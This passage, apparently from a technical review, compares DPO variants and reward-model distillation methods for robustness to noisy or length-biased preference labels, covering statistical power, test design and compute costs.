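e-DPO combines two ideas: a pessimistic penalty and an ensemble with different length biases. dp-DPO has the same penalty but only one reward model, and e-DPO generally beat it when short summaries were favoured. The penalty alone therefore can't explain e-DPO's advantage. Nor can the mere use of several reward models, since Fisch and colleagues saw no gain from an ensemble of checkpoints. What remains is the deliberate variation in length bias.

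Policies often matched the ensemble member with the opposite bias, which also supports this conclusion, but only indirectly. Fisch and colleagues recorded the closest member for each example, whereas the training loss selects one member for a whole mini-batch. The closest member on an example may therefore not have been the one used to train the policy on it.

At the other end of the range, where the data favoured long summaries, e-DPO did worse than d-DPO. This could be a drawback of pessimism, since caution can hurt performance when a single reward model is already good enough. But e-DPO would also do worse here if it simply pulled the policy away from whatever bias the data had, because the oracle itself favoured length.

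Knowledge of the bias seems to explain more of the gain than pessimism does. Fisch and colleagues used the same five mixtures for every training set, so they didn't need to know the direction of the bias, but they did need to know that length mattered. A developer who knew that could also balance the data directly, for instance by sampling from the 20% set 12,000 pairs with equal numbers of longer and shorter winners. Fisch and colleagues didn't train DPO or d-DPO on such a subset, so their experiment can't show whether the ensemble was better than this simpler correction.

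Separate evidence suggests that pessimism can help when nobody has chosen a bias to vary. Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, divides the preference data into equal parts and trains one policy on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. When generating text, it makes a response's probability proportional to the lowest probability any policy gives it, after a correction for each prompt. If three policies give a response 30%, 20% and 1%, PEPO uses the 1%. The researchers report that PEPO consistently improved on DPO for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 34 billion. Unlike e-DPO, PEPO applies the worst case directly to every response, so its success doesn't show that e-DPO's gains came from pessimism.

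### Helpfulness data without an added bias

Fisch and colleagues also trained policies on Anthropic's Helpfulness dataset without changing the mix of pairs. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a large language model, compared the responses.

| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-DPO against the starting model | 65.8% | 1.3% | 32.9% |
| d-DPO against the starting model | 65.6% | 1.0% | 33.3% |
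| DPO against the starting model | 64.2% | 1.0% | 34.8% |
| e-DPO against DPO | 49.7% | 3.4% | 46.9% |
| d-DPO against DPO | 48.2% | 3.6% | 48.2% |

All three methods clearly improved on the starting model. A lead of 30 points would be significant with as few as 40 prompts. The differences between the methods are much harder to establish. Against DPO, e-DPO's win rate was 2.8 percentage points higher than its loss rate. With 1,000 prompts, two equally good policies would show a gap at least this large more than a third of the time, and the gap would need about 4,700 prompts to be significant at the 5% level. The difference between 65.8% and 64.2% would need about 6,800 prompts per method to be significant at the same level, if the two sets of comparisons were independent.

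The paper gives neither the number of prompts nor a margin of error for these results. It calls the improvements on unbiased data modest but consistent, although d-DPO and DPO tied exactly when compared directly. It would be fairer to say that distillation did no harm here and that any benefit was too small to establish.

This matters for label noise because the "unbiased" pairs had no added skew but still contained the ordinary errors of human annotators. If distillation protected strongly against such errors, we would expect a visible advantage on this dataset. The test is not decisive, since some errors may be systematic and the reward models would learn those too.

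### DRDO on low-confidence pairs

Nath and colleagues provide the main comparison of e-DPO with another group's method. They tested DRDO, which trains a policy on reward scores and labels at once, against DPO and e-DPO. For one experiment they used TL;DR pairs whose annotators had rated their confidence from 1 to 9. One subset contained high-confidence pairs whose responses differed a lot in wording, and another contained low-confidence pairs with similar responses. They trained Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft language model, on each subset and on all the pairs.

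The policies then summarised 1,000 news articles, a different kind of text from the Reddit posts used for training. GPT-4o judged the summaries using a human-written summary as a guide, and the researchers swapped the order of the summaries to reduce position bias.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Mean confidence | DRDO's win rate against e-DPO | DRDO's win rate against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
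| All | 44,709 | 5.0 | 78.3% | 80.8% |
| High confidence, different wording | 10,136 | 7.3 | 80.9% | 79.1% |
| Low confidence, similar wording | 10,000 | 2.7 | 79.0% | 79.8% |

DRDO won by a wide margin in every comparison, but that doesn't show it is more robust to doubtful pairs. If it handled them especially well, its lead should have been larger on the low-confidence subset than on the high-confidence subset. Its lead over DPO was slightly larger there, but its lead over e-DPO was slightly smaller. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so both differences could easily be noise. The comparison also doesn't measure how much each method's summaries got worse when the pairs became more doubtful.

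The size of the lead is puzzling too. Nath and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each method's summaries with the human-written ones. DRDO won 47.2% of these comparisons, e-DPO 45.6% and DPO 41.5%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, DRDO should therefore beat e-DPO 52% of the time and DPO 56% of the time, far below the roughly 80% in the table. A difference in style may have influenced the judge more when it compared two policies than when it compared a policy with a human. That difference could be conciseness, which was one of the judging criteria.

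The comparison with human summaries is also the paper's closest thing to a test of e-DPO against DPO. In it, e-DPO did better by 4.2 points, a gap that would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the two sets of judgements were independent. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, DRDO won 62.0% of comparisons with e-DPO and 61.6% of those with DPO, which suggests that e-DPO and DPO were about equally good.

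This version of e-DPO was much weaker than the original design. Nath and colleagues used three reward models that differed only in the initial weights of their scoring layers, with no deliberate variation in length bias. They also trained these models with the Bradley-Terry loss alone, without the extra term they used for DRDO's reward model. DRDO's advantage may therefore come partly from a better reward model and not only from its loss.

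In another experiment, on UltraFeedback, DRDO's average win rate against the starting model, DPO and e-DPO was 72% to 76% for policies with 1.3 billion parameters or more. Wins were decided by the same reward model that had supplied DRDO's training scores. The result therefore shows that DRDO trained the policies to produce answers that this reward model scores highly, but it is weak evidence that the answers are better.

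Low confidence is also different from a wrong label, as Nath and colleagues point out, so none of these results measures resistance to flipped labels.

### The missing test with flipped labels

Other researchers have begun to use d-DPO as a baseline. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) includes it alongside DPO, cDPO and rDPO, a variant that corrects for a known rate of flipped labels. The policies are Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters, trained for one epoch on Anthropic's dialogues and judged by a reward model built on the larger Mistral-7B. Using a different model family for the judge avoids one weakness of the experiment by Fisch and colleagues. However, this judge was also trained on the dataset's preference pairs, so it may share errors with the reward model that d-DPO distils.

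No direct comparison of d-DPO or e-DPO with DPO on randomly flipped labels seems to have appeared by late 2026. Tests with randomly flipped labels are common, but they usually compare other methods. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* tests reward models and policies separately, with DPO, cDPO, IPO, rDPO and Dr.DPO as policy baselines. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) trains two reward models together and tests them with 0%, 20% and 40% of labels flipped. The methods it compares include cDPO and rDPO. Luo and colleagues compare their method with DPO and three variants that change the loss.

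### Designing the training data for a better test

Randomly flipping labels can change a dataset's length skew as well as its error rate. If the longer response wins 20% of pairs, flipping 30% of the labels at random raises that share to 38%, which would partly hide the selection bias. Starting from a balanced dataset avoids this, because random flips leave an even split unchanged.

A developer could relabel a large pool of pairs with a trusted reward model, then draw four training sets of equal size.

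| Training set | Pairs labelled with a longer winner | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced, all labels correct | 50% | 0% |
| Balanced, random flips | 50% | 20% |
| Skewed selection, all labels correct | 30% | 0% |
| Flips that favour shorter responses | 30% | 20% |

To create the last set, one would start from balanced pairs and reverse 40% of the labels that favour the longer response. The last two sets then look equally skewed, but only the last contains errors. The drop in quality from the first set to the second measures sensitivity to random flips, and the drop from the first to the third measures sensitivity to selection bias. Comparing these drops between methods shows which is more robust. Testing at more rates would show whether a method fails gradually or suddenly.

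Uniform swaps like those of Duan and colleagues are enough for the random flips. More realistic systematic errors would depend on each pair, as in *When Human Preferences Flip*, where the chance of a flip can depend on length. The researchers should make all the flips before they train any reward model, so that the ensemble learns from the same errors as DPO.

Tuning settings such as $\beta$ on clean labels gives each method information that would be missing in practice. Luo and colleagues chose their method's main setting using the loss on validation pairs from one noisy dataset, then kept it fixed at every noise rate. Another solution is to give every method the same small set of checked labels and count them as part of the available data.

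### Judging the responses

The judge should differ from the ensemble in both its base model and its training data. Luo and colleagues, using the benchmark of Cho and colleagues, compared responses to 2,000 prompts with a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model. A second judge from another model family, or a sample of human judgements, would help reveal errors that the first judge shares with the reward models. If a reward model also creates the training labels, a different judge should still check the results, even though the labelling model defines which labels are correct.

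Researchers should report the average length of the responses with every win rate. They can also estimate the win rate at equal length by fitting the judge's choices to a model that includes the difference in length, then setting that difference to zero. Both win rates are useful because, if people prefer longer answers to some prompts, the adjustment removes part of a real improvement along with the judge's bias.

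Several training runs are necessary because the seed can change the result as much as the method does. In the experiments of Luo and colleagues, the standard deviation across three runs of the same method ranged from 0.2 to 2.9 points and was typically about 1.2. The table shows how large a gap between two methods must be to be significant at the 5% level if both vary by that much.

| Runs per method | Smallest significant gap in average win rate |
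|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 points |
| 5 | 1.8 points |
| 10 | 1.1 points |

On the Helpfulness data, e-DPO's win rate against DPO was 51.4%, counting ties as half a win. If these runs varied as much as those of Luo and colleagues, a different seed could have erased that small lead.

### Controls for the ensemble

An ensemble of five reward models uses more compute than one, so comparing e-DPO directly with d-DPO is not quite fair. The most important control is d-DPO with a single reward model that gets the same total compute, for example through a larger base model. This control may well perform strongly, since Duan and colleagues found that a newer base model improved their reward model far more than ensembling did. Three further controls would separate the possible sources of e-DPO's gain.

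| Control | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| d-DPO with one reward model and the ensemble's total compute | Are several small reward models better than one strong one? |
| e-DPO with members that differ only in their seed | Does the gain depend on varying a known bias? |
| Distillation from the members' average margin, with the same KL penalty | Does it help to select the closest member? |
| DPO on a subset balanced by length | Is correcting the data enough? |

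If e-DPO beat all four controls on data with skewed selection, this would show that both its varied members and its loss help. If it also beat them on randomly flipped labels, the varied length biases would be an unlikely explanation for its advantage, and the case for pessimism would be much stronger.

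## Counting the extra computation and work

Reward models add several steps to DPO's single stage of training.

| Addition to DPO | d-DPO | e-DPO with $K$ members |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models to train | 1 | $K$ |
| Scoring passes over the dataset | 1 | $K$ |
| Stored margins per pair | 1 | $K$ |
| Samples from the reference policy | None | Needed for the KL penalty |
| New settings | Learning rate and training length of the reward model | The same for every member, plus $\gamma$, $K$ and the mix of pairs for each member |

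Storing five margins for each of 30,000 pairs takes only 0.6 megabytes. The KL penalty can add up to 50% more computation to each step if every pair in a batch comes with one sample from the reference policy, because the policy then trains on three responses instead of two.

### A formula for the cost

By a common rule of thumb, a language model needs about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter to process a token and about 6 to train on it. Suppose the dataset has $D$ pairs with $L$ tokens each, counting the prompt and both responses. The policy has $N_p$ parameters and trains for $E_p$ passes through the data, while each reward model has $N_r$ parameters and trains for $E_r$ passes. Leaving out the KL penalty, the costs are

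$$C_{\mathrm{DPO}} = D L N_p\,(6E_p + 2), \qquad C_{\mathrm{added}} = K D L N_r\,(6E_r + 2).$$

The 2 in the first formula is for computing the reference policy's probabilities, which can be done once and stored. The 2 in the second is for scoring with the reward models. If the policy and the reward models train for the same number of passes, the reward models add $K N_r / N_p$ times the computation of DPO. Five reward models as large as the policy bring the total to six times that of DPO, while five that are a tenth of its size add 50%. A ready-made reward model needs no training, so it adds only the scoring, which is 25% of DPO's computation if the reward model is as large as the policy and the policy trains for one pass.

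Scoring a response takes about as many operations as generating it, but much less time. The text already exists, so a reward model can process all the tokens at once, whereas a policy has to generate them one at a time. A model with 7 billion parameters has about 14 gigabytes of weights. The chip has to load them from memory once to score a 200-token response and 200 times to generate it. Batching lets many responses share each load, but the 200 steps must still run in sequence.

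Fisch and colleagues point out this advantage but don't measure it. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) measured something similar while building a system for collecting preference data. Their judge, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, rated about 12,000 samples an hour when it output only a score and about 800 when it wrote out its reasoning first. Scoring without reasoning was also slightly more accurate. This 15-fold difference in speed depends on how much text the judge writes, so it is only a rough guide to other cases.

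Scoring is also easy to spread across machines, since no score depends on another. Developers can load the reward models one at a time and no longer need them after storing the margins.

### The cost in chip-hours

Fisch and colleagues trained each policy on 32 TPU v3 chips and each reward model on 16, both at roughly 0.1 steps per second. A policy's 10,000 steps therefore took about 28 hours, and a reward model's 3,000 steps took about 8 hours.

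| Item | Chip-hours | Relative to one policy run |
|---|---|---|
| One policy | 889 | 100% |
| One reward model | 133 | 15% |
| Five reward models | 667 | 75% |
| Scoring 30,000 pairs with five reward models | 35 | 4% |

The table treats the rounded speed as exact and assumes that every ensemble member trains for all 3,000 steps, even though it uses only part of the data. The last row assumes that scoring a pair takes a third as long as training on it. The figures leave out evaluation, the supervised training before DPO and any separate sampling for the KL penalty.

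The 75% figure may not carry over to other projects. Counting repeats, a policy run covered 160,000 pairs and a reward model run covered 192,000. Both models were the same size, so by the formula a reward model should have taken about 1.2 times as much chip time as a policy, but it took 0.15 times as much. A likely reason is that the policy batches were too small for the hardware. They had 16 pairs for 32 chips, while the reward model batches had 64 pairs for 16 chips. If both had used their chips equally well, the five reward models together would have taken about six times as much chip time as the policy.

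Shorter training is an easy way to save compute. One pass through 30,000 pairs takes about 470 steps, which would reduce the compute needed to train a reward model from 133 to 21 chip-hours.

### Tuning

Developers usually train more than one policy. Fisch and colleagues tried seven values of $\beta$, which would take about 6,200 chip-hours at 889 chip-hours per run. The reward models don't depend on $\beta$, so all seven runs can use the same stored margins, and the ensemble adds only 11% to the total.

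Testing new settings for the policy takes more computation. Trying three values of $\gamma$ with each of the seven values of $\beta$ would require 14 more policy runs, or about 12,400 chip-hours, nearly 19 times the chip-hours needed to train the ensemble. The choice between a rising and a constant $\gamma$ made little difference, so a developer could start with one constant value.

Research comparisons multiply this computation again. Testing DPO and its four variants with seven values of $\beta$ on seven training sets takes 245 policy runs and about 218,000 chip-hours. A second seed for every run would have doubled that, which explains why the paper tests so few seeds. Melikidze and colleagues used a similar amount, about 200,000 GPU-hours, for all their experiments, including failed ones. They also found that the best settings for their reward ensemble depended on how they selected pairs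 and on whether they used the data for DPO or for training reward models, so settings from one project may not suit another.

### Comparison with online training

Online training needs the same reward models, but the policy has to generate new responses throughout, and every ensemble member has to score them. A policy run as long as the one above would produce 320,000 responses, two for each of 160,000 pairs. The table compares the added computation, assuming that generating a response takes 15 times as long as scoring it (the factor from the Qwen judge) and that e-DPO uses one sample from the reference policy per pair in the dataset.

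| Added chip-hours | e-DPO | Online training |
|---|---|---|
| Training five reward models | 667 | 667 |
| Generating responses | 52, once | 556 per policy run |
| Scoring responses | 35, once | 185 per policy run |
| Total for one policy run | about 750 | about 1,410 |
| Total for seven policy runs | about 750 | about 5,850 |

Offline training takes less computation than online training, mainly because several policy runs can share the same scores. Online training also has to keep all the reward models in memory while the policy trains, and five models with 7 billion parameters each take up 70 gigabytes. The extra computation and memory can still be worthwhile when the reward model is reliable. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, online responses scored by the true judge gave clearly better policies than offline responses did.

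### Cheaper ensembles

Ensemble members can share most of one network, or developers can merge them after training. The table gives estimates of the computation for five members trained for one pass. One unit is the computation needed to score the dataset once with an ordinary reward model. On this scale, one pass of DPO takes 4 units if the policy is the same size as the reward model.

| Design | Training | Scoring | Total | Separate score from each member |
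|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary reward models | 15 | 5 | 20 | Yes |
| Five low-rank adapters on a shared model | 10 | 5 | 15 | Yes |
| Five heads on a frozen trunk | 1 | About 0 | 1 | Yes |
| One model with the average weights of five | 15 | 1 | 16 | No |

#### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to them. For a $d \times d$ weight matrix, the correction is the product of a $d \times r$ matrix and an $r \times d$ matrix, where $r$ is much smaller than $d$. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $r = 16$, these two matrices together have 0.8% as many entries as the original. The members of an ensemble can share one copy of the frozen model, and each needs its own set of corrections, called an adapter.

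Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, built ensembles of five adapters for online training. They trained only 4.53% of the parameters for OPT-350M, a small language model, and 1.25% for Llama 2 7B. Most of the saving is in memory. Ordinary training of a 7-billion-parameter model typically needs about 112 gigabytes for the weights, gradients and optimiser, compared with about 15 gigabytes when 1.25% of the parameters change. Arithmetic falls by only about a third, because every token still passes forwards and backwards through the whole network.

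With Llama 2 7B, the adapter ensemble ranked 71.0% of test pairs correctly, compared with 68.5% for a single, fully trained reward model. With OPT, the figures were 69.7% and 69.4%. The comparison didn't include an ensemble of fully trained models, so these results don't show how much accuracy an ensemble loses by using adapters. The paper also reports calibration errors of about 0.5 for every method. These are hard to interpret because, at 70% accuracy, a model that gave each response an even chance on every pair would have an error of only 0.2. The high errors may come from the formula for the probability of winning, which is printed with the sign of the margin reversed.

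The adapters were too similar to give a good measure of uncertainty. Their disagreement rose quickly early in policy training, after which it hardly distinguished good responses from those of over-optimised policies. Zhai and colleagues therefore added a training term that rewards differences between adapters. They stack one of the two matrices from each adapter into a single large matrix, and the term favours a higher ratio of the sum of that matrix's singular values to its overall size. For five adapters with $r = 1$, this ratio is 1 if their rows are identical and $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24, if the rows are equally long and at right angles.

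With this term, disagreement grew more gradually as the policy moved away from its starting point, and accuracy with Llama 2 rose to 72.0%. Computing the singular values takes extra time, though the paper doesn't report how much. The method also fits the average score of the five adapters to the labels, so an individual adapter may not be a good reward model. This would be a problem for e-DPO, which matches the policy to individual members, so each adapter used in e-DPO should have its own Bradley-Terry loss.

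#### Many heads on one trunk

Developers can reduce computation by freezing the whole language model, called the trunk, and training several small scoring networks, called heads, on its output. Melikidze and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter reward model as the trunk. Because the trunk never changes, developers can run it once on each response, store the results and train any number of heads on them with almost no extra computation.

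Two extra terms in the training loss keep the heads' disagreement meaningful. The first is the earlier penalty that keeps scores centred on zero. The second holds each head near its own random starting weights, which prevents all the heads from converging on the same solution. This second term weakens as more data comes in.

The heads can combine the trunk's features in different ways, but they can't add a feature that the trunk lacks. If the trunk represents a long, empty answer much as it represents a thorough one, every head will give the two similar scores. Separate heads trained on length-skewed subsets could still vary in how they reward length, because length is easy to detect from the trunk's output. Using these heads as the ensemble in e-DPO would take very little extra computation, but Melikidze and colleagues used their heads only to choose which responses to label, so the effect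 on a distilled policy is unknown.

#### Averaging weights

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) trains several reward models from the same pretrained model and averages their weights into one model. This would fail for networks trained separately from scratch, but the weights of fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model stay close enough together that the averaged model is usually at least as accurate as the individual copies.

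Averaging weights can also filter out label noise better than averaging scores. Ramé and colleagues explain this with a simplified network in which one layer detects features and the next uses them. If each run learns a feature with probability $p$, averaging the scores of many runs gives the feature a weight of $p$. Averaging the weights of each layer gives it $p^2$, because each layer contributes a factor of $p$. A useful feature that 90% of runs learn keeps a weight of 0.81, while a feature that only helps fit a few wrong labels, and that 20% of runs learn, drops to 0.04. A bias towards length that every run learns keeps its full weight, because $p = 1$.

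With 25% of the training labels flipped, the weight average reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than the score average did. It was more accurate on summaries from new sources, but only by one or two percentage points at most. With correct labels, a policy trained online with an average of six reward models beat one trained with the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. The AI labeller that had produced the training labels also judged these comparisons.

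Weight averaging reduces the computation needed for scoring, which matters mostly online. In the example above, it would reduce scoring from 185 to 37 chip-hours for every online policy run, but only from 35 to 7 in total for e-DPO. It doesn't reduce training computation unless developers already have several reward models from a search for good settings. Averaging checkpoints from a single run would require less training, but was less accurate. Ramé and colleagues limited their ordinary ensembles to two members for computational reasons, while their weight averages combined up to ten.

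A single averaged model gives only one reward estimate for each response, so it can't replace the ensemble in e-DPO, which relies on differences between several models' estimates. It is better suited to d-DPO or dp-DPO, where its resistance to random label noise could be useful.

### Work that chip-hours don't measure

When a policy trained with DPO performs badly, the cause is usually the data, the settings or the training code. With distillation, the cause could also be a poor reward model, a formatting difference between the texts the reward model trained on and those it scored, or a mismatch between its scores and $\beta$. Some of these faults are hard to notice. For example, if a script stores the margins with the two responses swapped, the squared loss still falls normally while the policy learns the opposite of every preference. Developers can guard against this by checking how often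 the stored margins agree with the labels before training starts. They also have to score any pairs they add later, and may have to retrain the reward models if they correct many labels.

Putting an ensemble's members on a common scale takes extra work. Zhai and colleagues noticed that their reward models had different scales, so for their calibration tests they rescaled each model to make its largest margin 4.6, which corresponds to 99% confidence. This is easy to do, but it lets one extreme pair set the scale for the rest. If the largest margin is 20 and a typical one is 2, the typical margin shrinks to 0.46. Fitting the scale to held-out pairs, as described earlier, avoids this problem.

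The hardest work in e-DPO is deciding which biases to vary. Covering two biases at five levels each would take 25 reward models. At 133 chip-hours per model, that is about 3,300 chip-hours, nearly as much as four policy runs, and the ensemble could still miss a third bias that nobody had thought of.

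## Choosing between reward models and cheaper remedies

Developers can also protect DPO from unreliable preferences without training a reward model, by changing the loss, reweighting the pairs or combining several policies. These methods add no outside evidence about a pair, so each depends on an assumption about the data, such as that a known share of labels is wrong or that every pair should have the same margin.

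### Smoothing labels and correcting for flips

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell, a co-developer of DPO, proposed in 2023, assumes that every label is wrong with the same probability $e$. Its loss on a pair with implicit margin $m$ is

$$-(1-e)\,\log\sigma(m) - e\,\log\sigma(-m).$$

cDPO's loss is smallest at $m = \log\big((1-e)/e\big)$, where $e$ is the noise rate. This target is 2.20 if $e$ is 10%. *ROPO* (2024) reports that many studies have found noise rates of 20% to 40%, and over that range the target falls from 1.39 to 0.41.

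When many similar pairs address the same question, cDPO makes the margins too small. In the earlier example, where flips reduce a response's share of wins from 90% to 74%, DPO learns a margin of 1.05 instead of the 2.20 it would learn without flips. cDPO smooths the flipped labels again and learns 0.59.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct in the opposite direction. Writing $\ell(m)$ for the DPO loss, their robust DPO (rDPO) minimises

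$$\frac{(1-e)\,\ell(m) - e\,\ell(-m)}{1-2e}.$$

The rDPO loss, averaged over random label flips, equals the DPO loss on the correct labels. If a response wins a share $q$ of the recorded comparisons, the optimum satisfies $\sigma(m) = (q-e)/(1-2e)$. In the example this gives 0.54/0.6, or 90%, so rDPO recovers the original preference.

With one label per pair, the result is very different. Since $\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$, the rDPO loss simplifies to

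$$\ell(m) - \frac{e}{1-2e}\,m.$$

The second term of the rDPO loss falls without limit as the margin grows, so the optimal margin is still infinite. rDPO's gradient weight is $\sigma(-m) + e/(1-2e)$, which never drops below 0.33 at $e = 20\%$ or below 2 at $e = 40\%$, whereas DPO's weight approaches zero as the margin grows. On a flipped pair where the policy favours the better response by 2, rDPO's weight at $e = 20\%$ is 1.21, compared with 0.88 for DPO.

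Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO updates more aggressively in the wrong direction on pairs with flipped labels, and they rely on the correctly labelled pairs to outweigh those updates. Their guarantee also assumes bounded parameters and model outputs, which rules out infinite margins. rDPO therefore suits data in which many pairs provide evidence on the same question, and can't help when there is only one label.

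It also needs a good estimate of the flip rate. Suppose judges prefer a response 70% of the time and 10% of labels flip, so that response wins 66% of recorded comparisons. A developer who assumes a flip rate of 30% would infer a preference of 90%. At an assumed rate of 35%, the formula gives more than 100% and the optimum is infinite even with many labels. The rate may also differ between pairs, since noise comes partly from inconsistent instructions and annotators' uneven expertise, as *RE-PO* notes.

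rDPO's correction doesn't recover the information lost to label noise. In Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis, rDPO at noise rate $e$ needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels. That is 2.8 times as many at 20% noise and 25 times as many at 40%.

### The same margin for every pair

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) introduces IPO, which limits the margin without assuming a flip rate. DPO in effect maximises the average log-odds that the policy's response beats another one, and these log-odds are infinite when a preference is unanimous. IPO maximises the average probability of winning, which can't exceed one, so the KL penalty remains effective. The loss for a pair is the squared distance between the difference in log-ratios and $1/(2\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the strength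 of the penalty.

When a pair has many labels, the difference in log-ratios that minimises this loss is $(2q-1)/(2\tau)$. Randomly flipping a fraction $e$ of the labels multiplies this difference by $1-2e$. At 20% noise, every difference shrinks to 60% of its size, but the order of the responses stays the same. A smaller $\tau$ can undo the shrinkage.

A fixed margin may also be too small to change what the policy writes. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the reference policy favours the rejected response by more than $1/(2\tau)$ in log-probability, a policy with zero IPO loss still favours that response. In the earlier example, the reference probabilities are 0.01 for A and 0.04 for B, a log-probability gap of 1.39. At $\tau = 0.5$ the target margin is 1, so A would end up only 0.68 times as probable as B. The gap between whole responses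 can be far larger than 1.39.

Like d-DPO, IPO doesn't control the probability of responses outside the preference pairs. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives an example in which an optimal policy can put most of its probability on a response that the reference policy never produces.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also give an argument for keeping the reward model. Developers regularise it in standard RLHF, so it underfits the labels, which keeps the final policy close to the reference policy.

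### Results with flipped labels

Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 preference pairs, 40% of which had flipped labels. After 1,000 steps, a sentiment classifier gave rDPO's reviews an average score of 0.99, the same as for DPO trained on clean labels. With the noisy labels, DPO scored 0.88, cDPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82. The task suited rDPO because all the pairs concerned one simple quality, and the researchers had removed pairs with nearly equal scores.

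The same experiment also tested reward models, using online reinforcement learning to train the policy. An ordinary reward model trained on the flipped labels led to a score of 0.78, worse than DPO's. Smoothing the reward model's labels raised the score to 0.87, and applying the rDPO correction to its loss raised it to 0.94. An explicit reward model therefore doesn't protect against noise by itself, but developers could train one with the correction before distilling it. I expect this to help d-DPO too, since random flips would otherwise shrink the reward model's margins.

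*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* provides a broader comparison. It introduces PACMR-DPO, which learns how much weight to give each pair, and tests it on TL;DR summaries and Anthropic's dialogues. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B for one epoch with low-rank adapters. GPT-5.1 then compared each method's responses to 800 prompts with those of DPO trained on the same flipped labels. The table shows wins minus losses in percentage points.

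| Method | Summaries, 20% flips | 30% | 40% | Dialogues, 20% flips | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | −22 | −24 | −15 | −21 | −21 | −9 |
| IPO | −42 | −29 | −13 | −34 | −23 | −11 |
| rDPO | +33 | +41 | +41 | +25 | +33 | +22 |
| Dr.DPO | +44 | +52 | +37 | +40 | +44 | +24 |
| PACMR-DPO | +48 | +53 | +50 | +45 | +61 | +24 |

cDPO and IPO, the two methods with finite targets, lost to plain DPO at every noise rate, as they did on film reviews. One epoch may have been too short for DPO's infinite targets to do much harm, while the finite targets may have kept cDPO and IPO from moving far enough. In line with this, 63% of the comparisons between cDPO and DPO on summaries at 40% noise were ties. The methods that did well leave the target infinite and change how strongly each pair counts.

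This concern also applies to reward distillation, because d-DPO has finite targets. Its advantage would have to come from choosing a suitable target for each pair and correcting some labels, rather than from having a finite margin. Neither experiment included d-DPO.

### Learning how much to trust each pair

PACMR-DPO trains a small weighting network alongside the policy. Each step works as follows:

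1. The network reads the difference and the sum of a pair's two implicit rewards and outputs a weight between 0 and 1.
2. The policy takes a trial step on the weighted DPO loss.
3. The updated policy judges a second batch of pairs twice, once with the original prompts and once with copies translated into Chinese and back. Its verdicts on the originals serve as labels for the copies if it is at least 60% confident.
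4. The network changes its weights to make the verdicts agree better, and the policy then takes its real step.

The method needs no clean labels or known flip rate, but it assumes that reliable pairs lead to more consistent judgements. The learned weights partly support this assumption. On summaries with 20% flips, correctly labelled pairs had an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33. On dialogues with 40% flips, the averages barely differed, at 0.52 and 0.50. PACMR-DPO's lead over Dr.DPO is also too small to distinguish from chance in four of the six settings.

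Much of the benefit doesn't require a network. Replacing the learned weight with $\sigma(m)$ gave win rates within about three points of Dr.DPO's in every setting, which is unsurprising because Dr.DPO's weights are proportional to $\sigma(m)$ when its main parameter is 1. When the policy ranks a pair against its label by a margin of 2 ($m = -2$), multiplying by $\sigma(m)$ reduces DPO's weight from 0.88 to 0.10.

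These methods also do little against consistent errors. If annotators favour long answers, a policy that learns this preference will apply it just as consistently after the prompt is translated into another language and back. Dr.DPO did worse than plain DPO in the earlier experiment with flips that favoured shorter responses. Its small gains on random flips don't justify using Dr.DPO on data with a suspected systematic bias.

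### DPO-PRO: allowing for doubtful preference scores

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, assume that each pair comes with a probability $q$ that the first response is better. Their method, DPO-PRO, trains on the least favourable probability within

$$\sqrt{\rho\,q\,(1-q)}$$

of $q$, where $\rho$ sets the amount of caution. If the policy favours the first response, the method lowers the probability, and if the policy favours the second, it raises it. With $\rho = 0.1$ and $q = 0.8$, the probability falls to 0.67 and the target margin from 1.39 to 0.72. For any $q$ between about 0.35 and 0.65, the optimal margin is exactly zero. This is a sensible treatment of near-ties.

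If $q$ is 0 or 1, the allowed change is zero and DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO. DPO-PRO therefore has no benefit over ordinary DPO on a dataset with one label per pair unless developers smooth the labels or obtain scores from a judge, a reward model or more annotators. It takes little extra work only when such scores already exist.

Kim and colleagues tested it with Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback, using the Eurus reward model for both the original scores and the main evaluation. The table shows how often Eurus scored the policy's response above the dataset's chosen response.

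| Method | No noise | 30% noise | 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.008$ | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.1$ | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| Dr.DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |

The paper states that DPO-PRO outperforms the other methods on the reward-based measures at all noise levels, but its figures show DPO and Dr.DPO ahead at 30% noise. GPT-4o-mini, used as a second judge, also ranked them ahead at 30% and with no noise. DPO-PRO's advantage at 60% is hard to interpret because most preferences are then reversed, so a method can do better by learning less from them.

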